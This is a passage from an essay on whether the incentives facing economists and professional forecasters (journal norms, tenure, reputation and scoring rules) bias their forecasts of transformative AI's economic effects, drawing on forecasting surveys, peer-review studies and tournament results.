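The estimate of exaggeration relies on two simplifying assumptions, that each year is independent of the last and that all forecasters start from the same prior. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that if forecasters' priors differ, the estimate may be too high. They also say that overconfidence would fit the results, since forecasters who overrate their own analysis will give it too much weight even if they aren't trying to win.

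### Competition or overconfidence

More recent work on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter, has tried to separate the effects of competition from those of overconfidence. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) asked whether forecasters' errors could be predicted from how much they had just revised their forecasts and how far the last survey's published average was from their own earlier forecast. Forecasters already knew both, so neither would predict their errors if they were rational and honest.

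In 12 of the 15 series studied, forecasters overreacted to their own new information, and in all 15 they gave too little weight to the published average forecast. For economic growth, when that average was one point above a forecaster's earlier forecast, her new forecast was about 0.6 points too low, holding the size of her revision fixed. Forecasters who wanted to stand out would behave this way, because everyone else has also seen the published average and relying on it would not set them apart.

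Gemmi and Valchev then ran the same tests on the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which it releases only after five years and which don't have to attract clients. They found neither bias in eight of 11 series. The exceptions were consumer prices and two kinds of government spending. This is good evidence that competition explains the biases, although a single institution's forecasts give the test less power, and the Fed's staff may be less overconfident than other forecasters.

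In *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, Broer and Kohlhas studied the same survey and agree that forecasters revise too much. But they found that forecasters overreact to some public information and underreact to the rest, which existing models of strategic forecasting don't predict. They propose instead that forecasters are overconfident, believing their own information is more precise than it really is and more precise than other people's. They also found similar patterns among people who don't call themselves professional forecasters, which professional incentives can't easily explain. Gemmi and Valchev reply that the mixed results come from leaving each forecaster's earlier forecast out of the calculation.

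The dispute is unresolved, and its answer affects how forecasts could be improved. Anonymity or a different reward might change what a competitive forecaster publishes, but an overconfident one would publish the same number because she believes it. Under both explanations, forecasters give their own information too much weight.

Studies of earnings forecasts mostly find that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. An honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, whether it is above or below the consensus. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), reviewed by Marinovic and colleagues, found instead that forecasts above the consensus tended to be too high and those below it too low. But the evidence on analysts' recommendations to buy or sell shares points toward herding, or staying close to the consensus. Share prices react more strongly to recommendations further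 from the consensus, which suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and treat a departure as a sign of strong evidence.

### Who makes the extreme forecasts

If publicity drives exaggeration, forecasters who gain most from publicity should exaggerate most. Owen Lamont (2002) tested this with forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation that named economists gave *Business Week* between 1971 and 1992. *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (Mitchell and Pearce, 2004) reports that he found economists who owned their own forecasting firms made forecasts further from the average than others did, and that economists' forecasts moved further from the average the longer they had been in the survey.

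Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) found a similar pattern in another survey, the Blue Chip Economic Indicators, using growth forecasts from 1976 to 1996. The survey identified forecasters only by industry. Independent forecasting firms made more extreme forecasts than other employers did, but no industry leaned consistently toward high or low growth.

Mitchell and Pearce repeated the test on interest-rate and exchange-rate forecasts that named economists gave the *Wall Street Journal* from 1982 to 2002. Economists whose firms carried their own names made interest-rate forecasts 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than others did. Economists at commercial banks stayed closer to the average. This pattern fits the publicity explanation, because an employee of a large bank gains less from a lucky extreme forecast than someone whose firm carries their name. It also fits a simpler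 explanation, that people who start their own firms are more confident to begin with.

Mitchell and Pearce found that economists moved closer to the average forecast the longer they were in the survey, the opposite of Lamont's finding, although ten years made a difference of only about 0.04 percentage points. Economists who made extreme and inaccurate forecasts may also have dropped out to avoid bad publicity. The evidence, like the theory, is therefore divided on whether tenured economists will make bolder AI forecasts than their junior colleagues.

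### Named and anonymous forecasts

Comparing named with anonymous forecasts tests reputational pressure more directly. Forecasters who herd to protect their reputations should move further from the consensus when they are anonymous, while those who exaggerate to win attention should move closer to it.

The Survey of Professional Forecasters identifies its members only by code numbers. Dean Croushore, then an economist at the Philadelphia Fed, explained in 1993 that this would let economists forecast what they really believed. Someone who expected growth of 5%, for example, could say so without feeling pressure to conform. He also warned that forecasters who answer to nobody may take less care. A wide spread of anonymous forecasts could therefore reflect carelessness as well as candor.

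Marinovic and colleagues found that forecasts varied more in an anonymous survey than in a named one. Concern for reputation could explain this by leading named forecasters to make similar predictions. But the surveys had different panels, and Marinovic and colleagues suggest that the anonymous forecasters may have been exaggerating more. They recommend matching each person's forecasts across the two surveys, which is possible now that the Philadelphia Fed lets researchers see who is on its panel.

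Comparing anonymous forecasts with named ones will reveal little if forecasters submit their public numbers to the anonymous survey too, as Marinovic and colleagues suspected. Gemmi and Valchev report evidence that members of the anonymous panel, who also take part in many named surveys, do this. That would explain why forecasters in an anonymous survey could show signs of competing for attention.

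Economists may be less likely to reuse published forecasts in anonymous surveys about AI. An economist who has never published a forecast of AI's effect on growth has none to reuse, so anonymity could affect her answer more than it affects a bank economist's forecast of next year's inflation.

### When distrust of bold forecasters is reasonable

In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found that people who correctly predicted extreme outcomes were less accurate overall, both in laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal* forecasting survey. This gives people a reason to distrust bold forecasters that is unrelated to conformity.

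A forecaster who puts too much weight on noisy information will make many extreme forecasts, and a few of them will come true. For example, two forecasters might both start out expecting growth of 2% and then each receive a private signal, where the expectation and the signals all have a standard deviation of four points. The careful forecaster publishes the average of her expectation and her signal, while the reckless one publishes her signal alone. The reckless forecaster's expected squared error is twice as large, 16 compared with 8. But if growth turns out to be 10%, she has about a 20% chance of having been within one point of it, compared with 6% for the careful forecaster.

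An employer may therefore have good reason to stay wary of a forecaster after one spectacular success. Keynes complained that success only confirms people's belief that an unconventional investor is rash, and in this example the belief is correct. Similar reasoning could partly explain why young analysts lose their jobs over bold forecasts even when they have been as accurate as their colleagues. A young analyst has a short record, so an employer may learn something about her judgement from her boldness that he could not learn from her accuracy so far.

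Clement and Tse, whose work on stock analysts Marinovic and colleagues summarise, found, however, that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, and that analysts with better records were more likely to make them. Another study in the same review found that the boldest forecasters included both those with the best records and those with the worst. It is sensible to look at all of a bold forecaster's predictions, including those that failed, whether she foresaw a financial crash or the recent progress in AI.

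A penalty for bold forecasts can distort what forecasters say, because someone with good evidence of radical change may keep quiet to avoid looking reckless. But the penalty is not in itself evidence that economists are prejudiced against radical change.

### From next year's growth to transformative AI

The finding that forecasters exaggerate is the hardest to apply to AI timelines. Competing to be right when others are wrong works best when the outcome is known soon and someone tracks accuracy. The *Wall Street Journal* can name its most accurate economist within months, but nobody can judge forecasts of growth in 2050 until then. The remaining incentive to exaggerate is the attention a striking forecast earns when it appears, which probably matters more to a consultant or a public commentator than to an academic economist.

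With weaker competition, reputation might have more influence. Marinovic and colleagues review one study that found analysts herd more when the outcome is further away, and another that found they herd more when it is more uncertain. A forecast of transformative AI is extreme in both respects. But these studies compared horizons within ordinary business forecasting, where most people share a rough idea of what is normal. Patton and Timmermann (2010) found some evidence that economic forecasters disagree most at long horizons, where private information is of little use, and attributed this to differences in what forecasters believed from the start. Forecasts of AI's effects may likewise differ mainly because people hold different theories of growth and technology.

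The evidence on analysts' jobs applies only weakly to economists' AI predictions. A brokerage firm sees its analysts' errors every quarter and can act on them, but a university that hires an economist will not learn for decades whether her views on transformative AI were right, and may never check. Any harm to her career would come from how her views look to colleagues now, and analysts' careers are a poor guide to how large that harm would be.

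The size of these distortions is also hard to apply to AI forecasts. Differences of a fifth of a percentage point in interest-rate forecasts are far too small to explain a disagreement of several percentage points about growth. Distortions could be larger where private beliefs differ more, but these records do not establish that they are.

The recession record is more useful as a warning about how to read forecasts. Recessions occur in about one year in nine and economists have studied many of them, yet forecasts of the next year's growth gave almost no indication of whether a recession was coming. Transformative AI has never happened, so there is even less reason to treat an ordinary growth forecast as evidence that it won't. If an economist gives a 10% chance to growth of 15% and a 90% chance to growth of 2%, her average forecast is 3.3%. If surveyors ask her for the most likely figure,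 she can honestly answer 2%, and they won't learn about the 10% chance of much faster growth unless they ask for her probabilities.

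## Journals, hiring and promotion in academic economics

Academic economists get jobs and tenure mainly by publishing papers, and few make forecasts for a living, so the editors and referees of economics journals are best placed to punish an unusual view of AI. Editors and referees do seem to make speculative work on AI hard to publish, but there is stronger evidence that they object to its methods than to its conclusions.

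### Hardness bias

George Akerlof, a Nobel laureate in economics, argued in 2020 that economists value "hardness" too highly. He meant that they prefer equations to prose, statistics to interviews, and proof of causation to evidence of correlation. He used the term "hardness bias" for a preference so strong that economists neglect important questions that precise methods can't answer.

Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of ‘Hard’ Economics*, use this idea to explain why economists have contributed so little to longtermist research, the study of how present actions affect the very long-term future. Advanced AI is one of the main subjects of that research.

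According to Noy and Noy, almost every paper in academic economics is one of three kinds. A theory paper isolates a general mechanism and proves things about it. An empirical paper estimates the effect of one change on one outcome, such as the effect of class size on pupils' later earnings. A structural paper builds a model of a particular market or system, estimates its parameters from data, and calculates, for example, what would have happened under a different policy. Journals rarely accept other kinds of work, including forecasts. An academic would struggle to publish a paper on the most plausible path of growth over the rest of the century.

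Economists also limit the kinds of evidence a paper can rely on. An author can use interviews, case studies or historical accounts to motivate a model, but not as the paper's main evidence. Noy and Noy say that economists treat structured surveys of expert opinion the same way. This is a serious obstacle for research on transformative AI, because nobody has data from an economy with it.

Other work is acceptable but earns its author little credit. Noy and Noy's examples include books, papers in other disciplines' journals, policy work and anything highly speculative.

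One of their examples is a paper that would improve forecasts of AI timelines by accounting for strategic behaviour among AI developers and governments. It would have to combine recent data, experts' guesses and theoretical argument, so it wouldn't fit any of the accepted kinds of paper. Referees would discount the experts' guesses. Even if a journal accepted the paper, its author would gain less from it than from a careful study of how earlier automation affected employment.

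In late 2022, Noy and Noy listed recent papers in which economists, including the prominent Joseph Stiglitz and Philippe Aghion, had taken radical possibilities for AI seriously. All of them were unpublished working papers or book chapters, and economists tend to see book chapters as a place for papers that good journals won't publish.

Noy and Noy want economists to relax these norms at the margin rather than abandon them. They credit economists with stating mechanisms precisely and being much less likely than other social scientists to mistake correlation for causation. They also think hard methods suit some long-term questions very well, such as how much to save for future generations.

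Noy and Noy consider two other explanations for the neglect. One is that most economists either don't know about longtermism or reject it. They think ignorance is the more common problem, but that informing economists would not be enough, because economists already neglect many questions they know to be important. The other explanation is that economists study whatever governments and international institutions want to know. Noy and Noy reply that most economists would choose a paper in a top journal over a large research grant.

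That reply isn't entirely convincing, because they also say that interest from policymakers and funders helped produce the surge of economic research on the pandemic in 2020 and 2021. Economists wrote those papers under the same norms, although the pandemic at least generated data they could use.

The essay is weak evidence about what editors do, because Noy and Noy wrote it for a book on longtermism and don't compare rejected papers with accepted ones.

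### Tenure and the top five journals

Hardness bias matters for careers because the top five journals have so much influence over them. These are *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*.

Heckman and Moktan (2018), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, followed economists hired by the 35 highest-ranked American departments between 1996 and 2010. They estimated the economists' chances of getting tenure in their first tenure-track job, controlling for their total number of papers and citations.

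| Publications | Predicted chance of tenure |
|---|---|
| One paper in the top five | 29% |
| Two papers in the top five | 43% |
| Three or more papers in the top five | 63% |
| Best result for papers in any other group of journals | 24% |

For tenure, publishing in a top five journal seems to count for more than being widely cited. Among economists with at least three papers, those in the most-cited quarter who had no top five papers were no more likely to get tenure than those in the least-cited quarter who had one. Tenure committees may see merits that citations miss, so some of the advantage of top five papers could reflect better work. But the junior economists whom Heckman and Moktan surveyed expected an advantage even between two candidates whose papers were equal in number and quality. They put the chance that a committee would favour the one with top five papers at 89% or more.

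None of this is specific to AI. The top five economics journals accepted 6% of submissions in 2012, down from 15% in 1980, and Heckman and Moktan write that many young economists think a topic isn't worth pursuing if those journals won't publish it. If the journals are unlikely to take speculative work on AI, young economists have a career reason to avoid the subject even if they don't worry about what others think of AI.

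Noy and Noy warn that longtermist research is a bad career move for doctoral students who want a tenure-track job. They suggest that organisations hoping to promote such research approach senior economists, who have secure jobs and run the journals.

Tenure doesn't remove the pressure completely. Heckman and Moktan say that economists see a colleague who stops publishing in the top five journals as in decline, and they cite evidence that economists in the University of California system earn less if they don't publish in them. So the tenured professors who, according to Becker, agree with him only in private still have pay and standing to lose.

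### What economists want and what they expect

Most economists say they want the profession to take more risks. Andre and Falk surveyed nearly 7,800 economists in 2020 for *What's Worth Knowing?* (2025) and weighted the answers to represent everyone who actively publishes economic research in English. In 2022 they asked 1,136 economists to guess what the earlier respondents had said.

| Preferred change in economics | Share who want it | Average guess |
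|---|---|---|
| More important questions, even if causal evidence is weaker | 56% | 32% |
| More use of other disciplines | 79% | 41% |
| More disruptive research | 67% | 37% |

Editors largely share their colleagues' wish for more disruptive research. Among editors and advisory board members at the fifty leading journals, 65% wanted more of it. Yet 63% of economists said that incremental papers were easier for them to publish in good journals, and only 15% said that disruptive papers were. When choosing a topic, 80% of economists treated publishing in a high-level journal as a central consideration.

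A young economist may therefore avoid speculative work on AI because she expects a hostility that most of her colleagues don't feel. Referees who find a paper interesting can make the same mistake and reject it because they think it falls short of what the profession wants. This kind of caution could disappear quickly once people learn what the others think, like the calm in Latané and Darley's smoke-filled room. The joint statement on AI from July 2026 may already have had some of that effect.

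However, economists can easily favour disruptive research in general and still reject every disruptive paper they review. The survey also predates ChatGPT and didn't ask about AI. Andre and Falk acknowledge that they measured what economists believe about publishing, because no objective measure of the actual incentives is available.

They also mention, without testing it, that editors and referees may dislike publishing bad papers more than they dislike missing good ones. This would count against any paper whose quality is hard to judge, whether it predicts explosive growth or no growth.

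### One rejected paper

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on economic growth and existential risk, the risk that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably final. Growiec reported in 2025 that seven journals had desk-rejected it, meaning they turned it down without sending it to referees. He said an eighth sent it out, and the referees' reports were hostile.

Both referees complained that the paper lacked an empirical basis, and one objected that its probabilities were subjective. Noy and Noy's account would predict both objections. Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often humanity loses control of a superhuman AI, and that his main argument didn't depend on particular probabilities, since in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction would justify spending more to prevent it. One referee also thought the paper defined AI alignment too abstractly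 and was too absolute in assuming that an AI takeover would be irreversible.

Growiec thinks that journals favour empirical work even though AI changes so fast that any data on it are soon out of date. He also suspects that the idea of extinction scares editors away, and that they see nothing to gain from publishing a correct prediction of it, since nobody would be left to give them credit. But he points out that a journal can collect citations from a debate long before anyone knows who was right.

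Growiec's account is weaker evidence than it seems because it concerns a single paper, which he does not compare with papers of similar quality on other subjects. He also says the paper was well received at several conferences and seminars, so other economists may have liked it more than the journals did. That counts against the idea that colleagues shun anyone who raises the subject, although people who attend such talks may be unusually interested in it.

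Luck could explain part of the result. If journals accepted papers at random, a paper sent to eight journals that each accept 6% of submissions would be rejected by all of them 61% of the time. At journals that accept 32%, this would happen less than 5% of the time. Growiec names only one of the journals, the interdisciplinary *Futures*, which told him that the topic was outside its scope. Still, seven desk rejections suggest a more consistent cause than bad luck, whether the paper's subject, method or quality.

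Chance plays a large part in peer review. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the review.

The same work describes a 1982 experiment that makes referees' stated reasons hard to trust. Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve psychology articles to the journals that had already published them, but replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented low-status ones. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious methodological flaws. So Growiec's referees may have sincerely objected to his methods, or they may have disliked the paper for another reason and found fault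 with its methods afterwards.

One person who replied to Growiec reported getting about ten papers on transformative AI through peer review after many rejections, and found work on surviving a nuclear winter even harder to publish. If that experience is typical, the difficulty applies to research on unprecedented catastrophes in general and has little to do with what economists think of AI.

### Novelty in peer review

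Studies of thousands of manuscripts give a better idea of how reviewers treat unusual work, although none of the studies below covered economics journals.

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, obtained the records of more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They counted a manuscript as novel if some of the journals it cited rarely appear together in other papers' references, and as conventional if most of its journal combinations were common. A manuscript could be both.

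The average acceptance rate was 32%, and the rate for the most novel fifth of papers was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth. Editors were also more likely to send highly novel papers out for review, the stage at which they repeatedly rejected Growiec's paper. The gap was larger for conventionality, with the most conventional fifth accepted at a rate 19.9 points higher than the least conventional fifth, although this pattern was reversed at *Cell*, one of the most selective journals in the sample.

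Together, these results suggest that reviewers like some novelty in a mostly familiar setting. If economics journals behave similarly, an economist who adds AI to a standard growth model should do better than one who starts from a new framework. But the study doesn't measure how reviewers respond to alarming conclusions, which are very different from unusual reference lists.

Grant reviewers seem less welcoming of novelty. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 researchers at an American medical school each score 15 randomly assigned proposals from a pool of 150. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but very novel proposals scored lower. Because novelty itself was not randomly assigned, the most novel proposals may really have been less promising.

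The reviewers didn't know whose proposals they were reading or how other reviewers had scored them, and their scores were inconsistent with protecting their own interests. Boudreau and colleagues think the reviewers misjudged ideas that fell outside the established way of thinking. People can therefore mark down radical ideas even when they have no reputation to protect.

Teplitskiy and colleagues discuss a theory that could explain why journals and grant reviewers differ. The theory is that the author of a novel paper can use results to persuade sceptics, whereas a grant applicant asks reviewers to trust an untested idea. A paper on transformative AI is closer to a grant proposal in this respect, because the events that would confirm it haven't happened.

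Novel work also takes longer to be published and recognised. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022) summarises a study by Liang, Mao and Li of about 700,000 publications, which found that journals took longer to handle more novel papers. The World Economic Forum's *Why we might be overlooking important scientific breakthroughs* (2016) reports researchers' warning that judging papers by their first two or three years of citations makes it harder to win support for novel research. These delays would hurt an economist a few years from a tenure decision.

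Publication delays are especially damaging for research on AI. The median paper in a top economics journal appears about three years after its author first submits it, according to estimates that Andre and Falk cite. At that rate, a paper on the AI models of late 2023 would come out about now.

### Method or conclusion

If referees punished radical conclusions, one would expect them to reject such conclusions even in papers with impeccable methods. Several well-known papers got through.

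Charles Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, published a paper in the *American Economic Review* in 2022 in which economic growth eventually stops because the population is shrinking. Martin Weitzman argued in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2009 that standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down for catastrophic risks such as extreme climate change. In 2024, Jones published a paper on AI in which he weighed faster growth against the risk of human extinction. It appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, a newer sister journal that isn't one of the top five economics journals.

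These are all theory papers, and Noy and Noy say economists' standards work well for theory. The papers suggest that economists can publish startling conclusions if they derive them from clear formal models.

But Growiec and Prettner's paper was theoretical too, so a formal model isn't always enough. Jones and Weitzman were already famous, and editors may give well-known economists more room to speculate. Connections may also help. Heckman and Moktan cite a study that found economists publish twice as many papers in a journal while one of their colleagues edits it. Those papers also get 5% to 25% more citations than others, so editors may be using what they know about their colleagues' work rather than simply doing them favours.

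The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a leading American network of economists, has also produced a volume on transformative AI. The volume makes the subject more respectable, but it consists of invited chapters, which departments give much less weight than journal articles in tenure decisions. This fits Noy and Noy's observation about where such work appears.

A low count of articles on transformative AI in the top five journals could mean that editors reject such papers or that few economists submit them. Rejected papers leave no public record, so the count alone can't show which. Cautious conclusions don't guarantee publication in the top five. Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add little to productivity appeared in *Economic Policy*, which isn't one of them.

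An experiment could test whether referees penalise papers on AI and growth for their methods or their conclusions. Researchers could send referees two versions of a paper that use the same model and the same sort of evidence, one predicting growth of 2% and the other 15%. If referees rejected both equally often, they would be penalising the method. If they were harsher on the 15% version, they would be penalising the conclusion, or at least asking for stronger evidence, which can be reasonable for an unlikely claim.

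Even a penalty on methods alone would affect some predictions more than others. An economist who predicts that the next twenty years will resemble the last twenty can support the forecast with historical data, while one who predicts a sharp break has to rely on theory and judgement. Even if referees don't care what a paper predicts, those who insist on historical data will reject predictions of radical change, good or bad, more often than predictions of continuity.

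### How missing research becomes a low estimate

Economists who avoid a subject can lower the published estimates without making a low forecast themselves, if people treat the omitted effects as zero. Noy and Noy argue that this happened in the economics of climate change.

Their main example is the early model by William Nordhaus, in which damage to the world economy depends on the rise in temperature since preindustrial times:

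damage as a share of output = 0.00236 × (temperature rise in °C)²

Under this formula, warming of 3°C reduces output by about 2%, and warming of 6°C reduces it by about 8.5%. The formula leaves out uncertainty about the size of the damage and the possibility of abrupt, irreversible climate change. Noy and Noy attribute these omissions to hardness bias, saying that economists wanted a tractable equation and refused to use subjective evidence, such as experts' estimates of the most extreme risks.

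Most of the things economists found hard to model were disasters, which explains the direction of the error better than a taste for simplicity does. A simple formula could just as easily have been too high. With AI, many of the hard-to-model factors would speed up growth, such as AI that improves itself or robots that can do most physical work. Others, such as political resistance or a catastrophe, would slow it.

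In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists had tended to underestimate some important effects of global warming, though they noted that some projections were too high. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint, scepticism and dispassion make scientists wary of dramatic claims.

The comparison supports the idea that a profession can lean toward undramatic predictions while the public accuses it of alarmism. But Brysse and colleagues could compare older projections with what had happened since, and nobody can do that yet for transformative AI. The restraint they describe also comes from a sincere belief that cautious estimates are the responsible ones, rather than from fear for one's career. Scientists who hold that belief would probably give the same estimate anonymously.

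Growiec worries that if journals keep rejecting papers on transformative AI, the public and policymakers will conclude that economists are sure it will never arrive. They could draw that conclusion even if every economist were candid. The rejections could also influence economists themselves, because those who don't specialise in AI probably form their views partly from the literature. Their low forecasts would be sincere, but based on a literature missing much of the case for radical change.

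### Economists at AI companies

An economist who can work for an AI company has less to fear from journals. Korinek and Jones wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) with three other economists, and Anthropic's research institute published it as a working paper in September. The paper describes three possible paths to 2030.

| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with a world without AI |
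|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate.

Korinek and colleagues thank Acemoglu, David Autor and many other prominent economists for their comments, which suggests that leading economists do not shun people who write about such scenarios. But Korinek and colleagues state that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them, so the paper, like the joint statement, provides little evidence of whether economists would risk forecasting 15% growth.

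The paper also shows that economists can leave out radical possibilities without any pressure from journals. Its model covers only cognitive work, so it excludes rapid progress in robotics. It also omits some of the feedback by which automated research could speed up further automation, so it can't produce the explosive growth that Korinek and other co-authors found in a different model. Korinek and colleagues say this omission probably makes their estimate of AI's effect on innovation too low. They had no referees to satisfy, so they most likely left these things out to keep the model simple enough to use. However, economists who have spent their careers writing for journals may keep the same habits elsewhere.

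Jobs at AI companies can make radical work safer for economists, but an employer that sells AI may prefer research that makes AI look important. Economists who expect large effects are also more likely to want to work there. The scenarios paper isn't a clear example of either influence, because it considers modest change seriously and finds that AI's contribution to new ideas adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario.

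## Forecasting tournaments and questions that resolve soon

Forecasting tournaments ask for probabilities and score everyone by the same formula once the outcomes are known, without referees or hiring committees. If fear for their reputations makes forecasters understate how much AI progress they expect, they should become bolder when a contest rewards accuracy. In a large tournament in 2022, the forecasters with the best past records still expected less AI progress than AI specialists did, and much less than occurred.

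### What the Brier score rewards

Many tournaments use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster reports *q*, then:

expected score = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

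Her forecast affects only the second term, which is zero when she reports the true chance. If that chance is 10%, an honest forecaster's expected score is 0.09. Reporting either 2% or 18% worsens it by 0.0064, because both are eight points off. The Brier score therefore does not favour low forecasts.

A short record can still favour forecasters who understate the chance of an event. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who reports 2% outscores one who reports 10% whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 90% of the time. She scores much worse the other 10% of the time, so the scoring rule doesn't favour her on average, but people who see only one result will probably see her win.

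| Questions, each with a true chance of 10% | Reporting 2% beats honesty | Reporting 18% beats honesty |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 10% |
| Ten, independent | 35% | 26% |
| One hundred, independent | 6% | 7% |
| Ten, all decided by one cause | 90% | 10% |

Over many questions, the 2% forecaster scores better if fewer than 6% of the events happen. With ten independent questions, this requires that none of the events happen, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one cause decides all ten, either all the events happen or none do, so ten questions provide no more evidence about the forecasters than one.

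Questions about AI can come close to that last case, because a single advance in training can raise scores on all benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) at once. After a few slow years, even an employer who cared only about accuracy would prefer the 2% forecaster to an honest colleague. Low forecasts can therefore help a career even when nobody has decided to punish false alarms.

The blogger Scott Alexander described this problem in his 2022 essay "Heuristics That Almost Always Work". In one example, a security guard assumes every noise is the wind. He is right almost every night, but Alexander argues that a rock with the same message painted on it would be just as useful. In another, volcano experts look more accurate if they always say the volcano won't erupt than if they study it and sometimes raise the alarm.

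The Brier score would barely distinguish such experts from perfect forecasters. If a volcano has a one-in-a-thousand chance of erupting each year, an adviser who always reports a zero chance has an expected score of 0.001, and one who could foresee every eruption would score zero. Alexander's cases are invented, so they aren't evidence of how many real forecasters behave this way. But they show how a long run of correct forecasts that nothing will change can be almost no evidence that someone would recognise a coming change.

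### How people become superforecasters

IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, a competing team that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped lead, named its most accurate members the first "superforecasters". According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, the tournament showed that organisers can find unusually good forecasters by tracking accuracy.

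A former participant writes in Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes about 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. That fits the table, where the 2% forecaster has only a 6% chance of beating the honest one over 100 independent questions. So people are unlikely to have become superforecasters just by shading every forecast down.

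But most of the questions concerned events a few months away, such as elections and conflicts. A forecaster who assumed that governments usually survive and wars usually don't start would have done well, and her score wouldn't have shown whether she could recognize the start of a technological revolution. Selecting forecasters by these scores could produce a group that leans toward expecting continuity, even if every member reports exactly what she believes. Hadshar (2023) notes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events.

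### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked them questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated with others of their own type, and finally in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that helped others become more accurate.

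By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, including the probabilities each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
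| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' errors look worse than they are because the four outcomes were related. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 3 in 100,000 that all four would happen. If progress in language models decided all of them, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%. The true figure is probably closer to 2.3%, which is still low.

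Scored as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters' forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' have 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. If none of the four outcomes had happened, the superforecasters would have scored 0.01, which is nearly perfect, and the experts 0.08.

### Too pessimistic about AI, too optimistic about hydrogen

The same forecasters expected too much progress in climate technology, although a general fear of false alarms should have made them expect too little change in every field. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million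 among experts.

The tournament results only partly fit the claim that incentives push forecasters toward conservative AI predictions. A penalty for predicting any radical change can't explain the climate forecasts, but herding could explain both the AI and climate errors if the accepted view in 2022 was optimistic about green technology and cautious about AI.

Superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did on all four AI questions and both climate technology questions. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. Across all the questions that resolved, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate. A habit of discounting enthusiastic claims about technology would produce this pattern even if superforecasters didn't care about their reputations.

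The experts' errors are also evidence against the opposite claim, that working on AI makes people exaggerate its progress, because the AI specialists predicted too little progress.

Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur, or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

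This success of "no change" is what one would expect from Alexander's essay. It gives forecasters a sensible reason to start from the status quo and employers a sensible reason to trust those who do. But assuming no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, and a score averaged over 38 questions can look good despite a large failure on the few that matter most.

Short-run accuracy didn't show whose views on the distant future to trust, as the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the superforecasters' poor forecasts of AI benchmarks don't prove that their low estimates of AI risk in 2100 are wrong, but their status as superforecasters isn't much reason to believe those estimates either.

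### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

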